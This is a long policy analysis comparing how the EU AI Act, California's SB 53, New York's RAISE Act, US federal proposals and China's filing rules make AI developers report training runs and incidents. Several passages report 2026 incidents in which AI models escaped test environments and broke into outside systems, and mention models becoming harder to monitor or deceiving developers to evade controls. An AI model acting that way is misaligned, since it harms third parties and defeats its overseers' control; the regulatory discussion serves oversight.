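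The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. The American rule uses this pressure only to keep computing power from China and a few other countries, and a government can comply without requiring any safety reports. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would use similar pressure to make countries regulate their AI developers.

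### What the three firms would file

The 2024 proposal would have applied to the running example if the firms were American or located in the United States. The rules now in force depend mainly on where the data centre is and whether a Chinese company uses it. The table is for a developer that isn't Chinese.

| Firm | 2024 proposal | Now, with the data centre in Texas | Now, with the data centre in Malaysia |
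|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Quarterly notice of the run, then answers about security, weights and test results | No federal report on the run | No federal report on the run, but the provider will ask who owns the company |
| Cloud provider | Notice of the cluster, then answers to BIS's questions | No federal report on the cluster | Checks on its customers' ownership |
| Leasing company | Possibly notice of the cluster, if BIS treated it as having acquired one | Nothing until it sends chips abroad | An export licence for the chips, or a report if the American exemption applies |

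The exemption is hard to apply to the Malaysian case when different companies own and operate the chips. It depends on whether the final recipient or user is headquartered in the United States, and the leasing company, the cloud provider and the developer could each arguably be that recipient or user. If only the leasing company were American, it would need to ask BIS whether the exemption applied before shipping 120,000 chips on the basis of a report.

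If the developer were Chinese, the Malaysian data centre would supply it with 160 times the threshold, and the chips would need a licence for that use. BIS would learn the customer's identity and the size of the cluster from the licence application, probably before training started.

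## The European Union's AI Act and its AI Office

The United States dropped its quarterly reports before the first filing, but the European Union (EU) went ahead with its own law. The AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies answer to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

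The European Commission's AI Office is the closest existing example of a body above the state that supervises AI developers directly. Unlike chemical firms, which report through their governments, AI developers report to the Commission itself, so no national government can withhold their reports. This works because EU law can bind companies in all 27 member states without separate national laws. Those states took decades to give the EU this much power, and a new AI agency couldn't count on getting it. The agency could more easily copy the EU's incentive to comply, because developers that defy the Commission risk losing access to a market of about 450 million people.

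### Two tiers of models

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model belongs in this tier once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The running example would pass both thresholds within its first three days.

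A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the upper tier, based on criteria such as its abilities or number of users. This allows the AI Office to cover models that are dangerous despite using little computing power, but only if it finds out about them.

The guidelines are much more lenient towards companies that retrain somebody else's model. Such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the running example's model, that would be about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Another company could add 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of training, thirteen times the systemic-risk threshold, without taking on any duties to the AI Office. A fraction makes sense for small models, but a fixed limit would be safer for the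 largest ones.

### What a developer has to do

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The official text of this rule, the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires the notice to show that the model meets this threshold. In practice, the developer submits its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Article 52 does not require the developer to name the data centre or the owner of the chips.

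The two weeks for giving notice can start long before the developer crosses the threshold. Developers reserve computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will cross it, according to an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The developer in the running example would know when it signed the contract for 120,000 chips. Even if it noticed only on crossing the threshold, the notice would be due on day 17 of the 100-day run. Under the American proposal, a late decision to train could have gone unreported until day 90.

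Developers in both tiers must write and update technical documentation, but they hand it over only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. An annex to the Act lists the required contents, including the model's size, the origin of its training data, the amount of computation and time used for training, and the energy used. An official could check these figures against each other, but because the developer supplies all of them, the check would catch careless errors more reliably than fraud.

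The European Commission's *Article 53* also requires developers to adopt a copyright policy, give product makers enough information to use the model properly, and publish a summary of the training data. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the AI Office issued a template for the summary in July 2025. For data collected from websites, large developers have to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. This list would be much more useful to a newspaper checking whether a developer had copied its articles than to a safety inspector.

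Free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. A non-EU developer must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model, and the representative keeps copies of the documents and deals with the AI Office (Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*).

The upper tier adds four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces. The developer must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour; assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use; report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. A developer that rents its chips can meet the last duty only with the cloud provider's help, so it will need to write security requirements into the contract.

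### The Code of Practice

The Act uses phrases such as "without undue delay", which could mean a day or a month. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that turns such phrases into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for the upper tier of models.

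Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework that explains how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. The framework must set risk levels in advance, defined partly by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards for each. The developer must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model, then send it to the AI Office within five working days.

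The developer must also send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the day of release. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to send the full report. It must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

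These reports are far more useful than the OECD's questionnaire because they concern a particular model and include test results. Their weakness is timing. If the AI Office receives a report on the morning of a model's release, customers will be using the model before the office's staff have finished reading it.

The Code's deadlines for incidents depend on the harm, and run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

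| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that.

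OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign still have all the duties in the Act and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Refusing therefore saves little work, but it leaves a company free to argue about what "undue delay" means.

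### What the AI Office can do to a developer

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. A regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission require access to the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal how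 officials are testing. This is sensible because a developer that could see the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

The Commission can then order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

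These fines are large enough to matter. A company with annual sales of about $19 billion could be fined about as much as the computing in the running example would cost, which is $576 million at $2 an hour for each chip.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. More than 30 companies received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

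Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese news outlet Yicai. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI should have reported the breach to the AI Office within that time.

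Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

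By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

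The outcome of the investigations may depend on an exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research or development before putting them on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans reply that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it includes risks that arise from a model's development. The argument seems strong for a model that the company later sells in the EU, but much weaker for one it never releases. If the lawyers are right, developers would have no duty to report some of the incidents that a supervisor most needs to know about.

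### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act. The new law postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The rules for general-purpose models stayed in place (DLA Piper, 2026). With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and it has new powers to investigate them (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). When a company's chatbot runs on its own model, the AI Office can therefore trace a problem from the model to the product, whereas previously a national authority might have had to handle part of it.

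### No licence, and no reports from the data centre

The Act doesn't require a licence to train or release a general-purpose model. The developer in the running example would notify the Commission and start training. The Commission can intervene only if it finds a reason to. This is much less strict than the licensing that ControlAI proposes, and it relies on the AI Office to notice a problem in time.

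Cloud providers and chip owners have no comparable duties under the Act. Its chapter on general-purpose models applies to those who put the models on the market, so a company that only rents out computing power doesn't have to report its customers, their training runs or its own clusters, and a leasing company doesn't have to register its chips. The AI Office's power to demand information about a model also applies to the model's developer, which makes it hard to obtain the bills that would confirm a FLOP figure.

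In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point to this weakness. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results. Having cloud providers report each training run above 10^25 FLOP would be an easy way to start. Part of the evidence may already exist, because a separate EU energy directive requires operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use every year. But it covers only data centres in the EU, and the largest training runs mostly take place elsewhere.

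The Act also does little to regulate a model that its developer uses only in-house. The developer's researchers could use such a model to design its successor, and the AI Office might not learn of it until the successor went on sale.

### Is the Act too heavy, or the Office too small?

Businesses complain mainly about the burden. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. They later got a delay for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. The Commission replies in its *General FAQ* that its approach lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. The burden on the upper tier, which includes writing a safety report, also looks modest next to the cost of training, which the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*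 (2024) put at tens of millions of euros for a model at the 10^25 threshold.

The threshold itself is harder to defend. In 2024, a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. As chips improve, more developers will pass 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Office will have to read reports on models that are far behind the leaders. Better training methods will also let some dangerous models stay below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but this will solve the problem only if it does so regularly. A low threshold does less harm under the Act than it would in a licensing system, because a developer can keep training while officials decide whether its model deserves attention.

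The most serious criticism is that the AI Office has too few staff. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one for each company that received a request in August, while the leading developers can assign far more people to a single model.

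The Commission can call on a panel of 60 independent experts and hire others for particular evaluations. It has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office sufficient resources, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of the negotiated text. Outside experts can test a model for a few weeks, but they can't replace permanent staff who know each company well enough to notice when a report omits something included the year before.

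### The running example on sale in Europe

Suppose the developer is American, has signed the Code and trains its first systemic-risk model in Texas. It signs the contract for the chips on 1 October 2026 and plans to release the model in the EU on 1 June 2027.

| Date | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| By 15 October 2026 | Notify the Commission that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP |
| By 12 November 2026 | Finish its safety framework, if it gave notice on the last possible day |
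| 1 January to 10 April 2027 | Nothing specific to the run while it trains, apart from assessing risks, keeping records and protecting the model |
| By 1 June 2027 | Appoint a representative in the EU, publish the training-data summary and send the model report |
| By 1 December 2027 | Update the model report, if this is still one of its most capable models |

If the model broke into another company's computers during a test in March, the developer would have five days to report it, unless the research exemption applied. The cloud provider and the leasing company would never have to file anything under the Act. If the developer cancelled the European release and kept the model for its own researchers, it could argue that most of its duties no longer applied.

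## California, New York and the 2026 proposals for a US federal law

Within the United States, AI developers report mostly to state governments, because no federal law requires them to report their training runs. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a third, enacted in Illinois, that covers safety frameworks and incident reports. A voluntary federal scheme and several plans for a compulsory one appeared in 2026.

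### Who has to report

The California and New York laws cover anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into two runs, as it might have done under the abandoned federal scheme. Intended compute also counts, so the running example would come under California's law on its first day rather than on day 25, when it passes 10^26 operations.

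Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. This protects small companies, but a start-up with rich investors and few customers could spend $576 million on the computing in the running example and still not count as large. It would have to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about its model, but neither law sets a fine for a smaller developer that fails to do so.

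The table compares the final texts of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *S. 8828*. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and S. 8828, the amended version, in March 2026.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has happened |
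| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | No rules in the Act |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
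| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### What a large developer files

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased weights. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without real human supervision, or escaped control. The developer must review its framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

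California and New York can each sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, so developers have a reason to promise little in it. New York requires frameworks to describe the developer's methods "in detail", which might help a court deal with one that says little.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. The system cards that companies already publish can serve as these reports, so the extra work is small. Developers can black out trade secrets and security details. They must keep the full text for five years but don't have to send it to the state. Neither law requires developers to report the amount of computing, the number of chips or the location of the data centre.

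The reports on internal use are the most original part of both laws. A large developer has to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models in-house. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, under which a developer that never releases a model can argue that most of the rules don't apply to it. But California lets developers set their own reporting schedule, and a company could argue that one summary a year is reasonable. New York's version is better because the office has to agree to the schedule.

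California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. If a fired employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. An engineer with no safety role has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of violations of the law.

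New York dropped whistleblower protections and an outside audit requirement from the RAISE Act during final negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the state's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could matter more in the long run, since the office could ask for FLOP figures without a new law.

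### Incidents that nobody has to report

Both states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It can be one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from one of the catastrophic risks described above
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

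If a thief copied all the weights in the running example, the theft would not be a reportable incident as long as nobody had been hurt. The EU's Code of Practice would require the developer to report it within five days.

According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53's definition of a reportable incident didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026, and the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls that a mistake. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts only if the model also deceived its own developer. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it wouldn't have helped, because the break-in wouldn't have been reportable.

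No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 seems to have become public in the law's first eleven months. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell how many the state has received. The state's Office of Emergency Services must start producing anonymised summaries of incidents in January 2027, and New York's office must start a year later.

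An international body would have trouble getting these reports too. California may forward incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government. New York may share them with "other governmental entities". That phrase might include foreign ones, but a court could easily read it more narrowly.

### California's plan to go further

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans in September 2026. The order revived parts of a tougher bill that he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). To prepare for outside checks, he also signed a law that sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and another that creates a state register of AI auditors.

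The recommendations that followed in November are much stricter than SB 53. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents. The state could order a dangerous model to be shut down immediately in an emergency, and it could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

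Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The published summary leaves open whether companies would have to pass the independent tests before they could continue training, or only undergo them and publish the results. Requiring a pass would effectively give California a licensing system, while requiring only testing and publication would give it a better version of SB 53.

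### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The White House had become more interested in testing after April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the first time the administration had explored government review before release.

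Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government and the developer then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can fix security weaknesses in their systems early. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

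Participation is voluntary for developers. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. The scheme selects models only by their hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside it.

The government does have other ways to restrict a model. CSIS notes that on 12 June it used export controls to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who aren't US citizens. That power is strong, but it was designed to keep technology from foreigners, and it does little about a model that is dangerous when Americans use it.

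### OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's

The two companies published competing plans for a federal law in June 2026. Both plans would use government testing or outside evaluators to check what developers report about themselves, but they differ on what should happen when a model does badly.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that already tests models under voluntary agreements with five leading developers. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

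OpenAI's proposal would also require annual outside audits and regular independent assessments of models used in-house. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI argues in a later article, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise and access.

Anthropic (2026) proposes obligations for companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover rich start-ups that a revenue test alone would miss. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish summaries of the results and, every six months, a report on their overall risks.

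At least one independent evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the company's best models, then publish its own review. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations.

Anthropic lists options for blocking a release but doesn't choose among them. An agency could act if required reports or evaluations were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or given too little access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law might require the agency to go to court first, with a faster procedure for emergencies.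 Anthropic would support Congress overriding state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strictest measures in its plan.

### Bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, also includes incident reporting. The draft implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line critique of OpenAI's plan of the same title. Khan thinks salaries and secure computers would strain that budget more than running tests would.

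Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and AI systems that show certain warning signs of it, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It hasn't passed. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar wants the Congress that starts in January 2027 to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Democrats will control both houses, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump rejected much milder measures in his order.

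### Which of these are licences?

| Law or plan | What the developer does before release | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publishes a transparency report | Nobody |
| RAISE Act | Publishes a transparency report and registers | Nobody, once the developer has registered |
| June 2026 order | Gives the government access, if it wants to | Nobody |
| OpenAI | Submits the model to CAISI | Nobody |
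| Anthropic | Tests the model and works with an evaluator | An agency or a court, under some options |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Can't legally release a banned system | The government, by enforcing the ban |

None of them is a full licence of the kind ControlAI proposes for training. New York's disclosure statement looks most like one, because no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without it. But it is a registration, because developers file names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act doesn't make filing depend on whether the model is safe. Anthropic's options come closest to a licence in practice, because a developer that skipped its evaluation could lose the right to release its next model. The Sanders–Casar bill goes beyond licensing, because developers could not get permission for a banned system.

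### Reporting or licensing?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, argues for starting with reports. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in methods that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. Reports let officials collect evidence in the meantime from the companies that have most of the expertise. They also cost little. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and close to what the industry already does, while the most demanding ones failed.

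The evidence argument has weakened. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including models that found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. Officials who already know that a danger is real need the power to act on it more than they need another report about it.

Supporters of licensing point out that a report can't stop a release. Khan makes this argument against OpenAI's plan, which would let a developer read CAISI's warning, publish it and release the model anyway. The developer might have to pay damages later, but they wouldn't undo an engineered epidemic. The deadline makes this worse, because CAISI would be most likely to miss it when it was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which seems an easy improvement. Khan also grants that OpenAI's design keeps a single government office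 from deciding what companies may publish. That power is a serious concern when the office answers to a president with strong views about particular companies.

Giving an agency court-supervised power to block releases, as some of Anthropic's options do, looks like the best compromise. Developers wouldn't have to wait for permission, and the agency would need a specific violation or finding before it could act. But this power would still depend on tests that often give unclear results, and it wouldn't cover models that a company uses only in-house.

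Both approaches raise the concern that incumbents would benefit. An audit would cost OpenAI or Google a tiny part of its revenue, but Khan compares it to a tollbooth that start-ups reach just as they try to compete with the leaders. High thresholds would reduce this problem, but OpenAI doesn't specify any. Incumbents could also gain influence over the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers, who would also supply the measurements. Khan argues that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could assess them itself, without a new industry of private assessors. That sounds right to me, as long as Congress funds salaries high enough to attract the necessary staff.

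Reporting duties depend on somebody defining a reportable incident, and OpenAI's plan leaves "critical safety incident" undefined. Khan compares the plan with a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable attack. Without a definition, a company can't breach the duty to report, and a whistleblower who reports a suspected breach can't be sure of protection.

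The state laws define incidents clearly but too narrowly. Anthropic's proposal would at least cover stolen weights even if nobody was hurt. But it would still require reports of loss of control only if someone was killed or injured, so it might well have missed the break-ins by the company's own model in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's proposal would cover only "deployed models", which could exclude a model that escaped during pre-release testing. It would be better to define incidents by what the model did, such as entering a computer system without permission, and leave the question of harm to the investigation.

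### The running example in California and New York

Suppose the developer is based in California, has revenue above $500 million and trains its first model of this size in Texas from 1 January to 10 April 2027. Its safety framework should be online when training starts, because SB 53 has no grace period. The developer doesn't have to notify California of the training run.

If an AI model breaks into another company's computers during a test in March, neither California nor New York gets a report unless somebody is hurt, the damage is enormous or the model deceived its developer. If the developer's researchers start using the finished model in-house in April, California might not get a summary of the risks until July under the quarterly schedule.

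The developer files a disclosure statement in New York before releasing the model on 1 June, and publishes its transparency report on the day of release. If it forgets to file the statement, New York's office can fine it only $1,000 a day. Even the maximum fine, $3 million for a repeated violation, is what the developer pays for about twelve and a half hours of computing. The Attorney General could seek several fines at once, but a fine tied to revenue, as Anthropic proposes, would be much harder to ignore.

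Under the June order, the developer could let the government test the model in the spring, or decline. Under OpenAI's plan, it would have to submit the model to CAISI. If the law allowed CAISI 30 days and the developer submitted the model on 1 May, it could release the model on 1 June even if CAISI hadn't finished. Under the strictest of Anthropic's options, an evaluator's finding of serious danger could keep the model off the market until the developer fixed the problem.

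The cloud provider and the leasing company have nothing to file in either state. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have put duties on computing providers as well, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers, as CSIS points out. California would therefore have no second report against which to check a developer's claim that it had stayed under the threshold.

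## China's filing and security assessment before release

Since August 2023, China has had something close to a law requiring companies to wait for official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. Neither the European Union nor the United States has such a law. China's Internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), checks chatbots and image generators before the public can use them. The process is officially a filing, but in practice it works much more like a licence, because officials test the model and the company has to wait for the result.

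### What triggers the duty

The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA provides in English. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means that it could influence what people think or bring them together to act.

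An earlier draft required an assessment of every public service (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording looks narrower, but according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, it covers all typical chatbots and image generators.

The filing requirement doesn't depend on how much computing was used in training. A public chatbot trained with 10^22 FLOP needs the same filing as the model in the running example, which took about 40,000 times as much. A company that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't have to file, because the rules exempt anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Military research and overseas operations are also exempt, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*.

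### Two filings for one chatbot

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer it as a chatbot. It has to file twice.

It files once with the algorithm registry, which the government set up in 2022, mainly for software that recommends videos, news or products. Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, lists four documents:

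- a signed commitment
- a description of how the company meets its responsibility for the algorithm's security
- the company's own assessment of that security
- a text for publication.

The company also gives its name, the type of service and algorithm, and the field of use. It must file within ten working days after the service starts. The CAC then has 30 working days to issue a filing number or refuse with reasons, according to Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*. Both the companies that run a service and those that supply its technology have to file, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). ChinaTalk's interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 suggested that this registration was largely a formality.

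The generative AI filing is much harder. The company applies to the provincial cyberspace office, which passes the application up to the CAC, and officials test the model directly in several rounds. The process typically takes two to five months. If the company had built its chatbot on somebody else's approved model, it would need only a simpler registration with the local office. This division of work is sensible because thousands of products may use the same few models.

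By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 full filings at the end of 2025, so officials approved almost 500 more in ten months. A government can evidently check many models before release, although these numbers don't show how thorough the checks are.

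Each product must display its model's name and the filing or registration number. Foreign companies must comply too, because the authorities can block a foreign service that breaks the rules. Apple's AI service completed its filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### What the tests cover

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes how to assess a service. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the details. The standard's methods can be used by companies on their own models, and by officials and outside evaluators.

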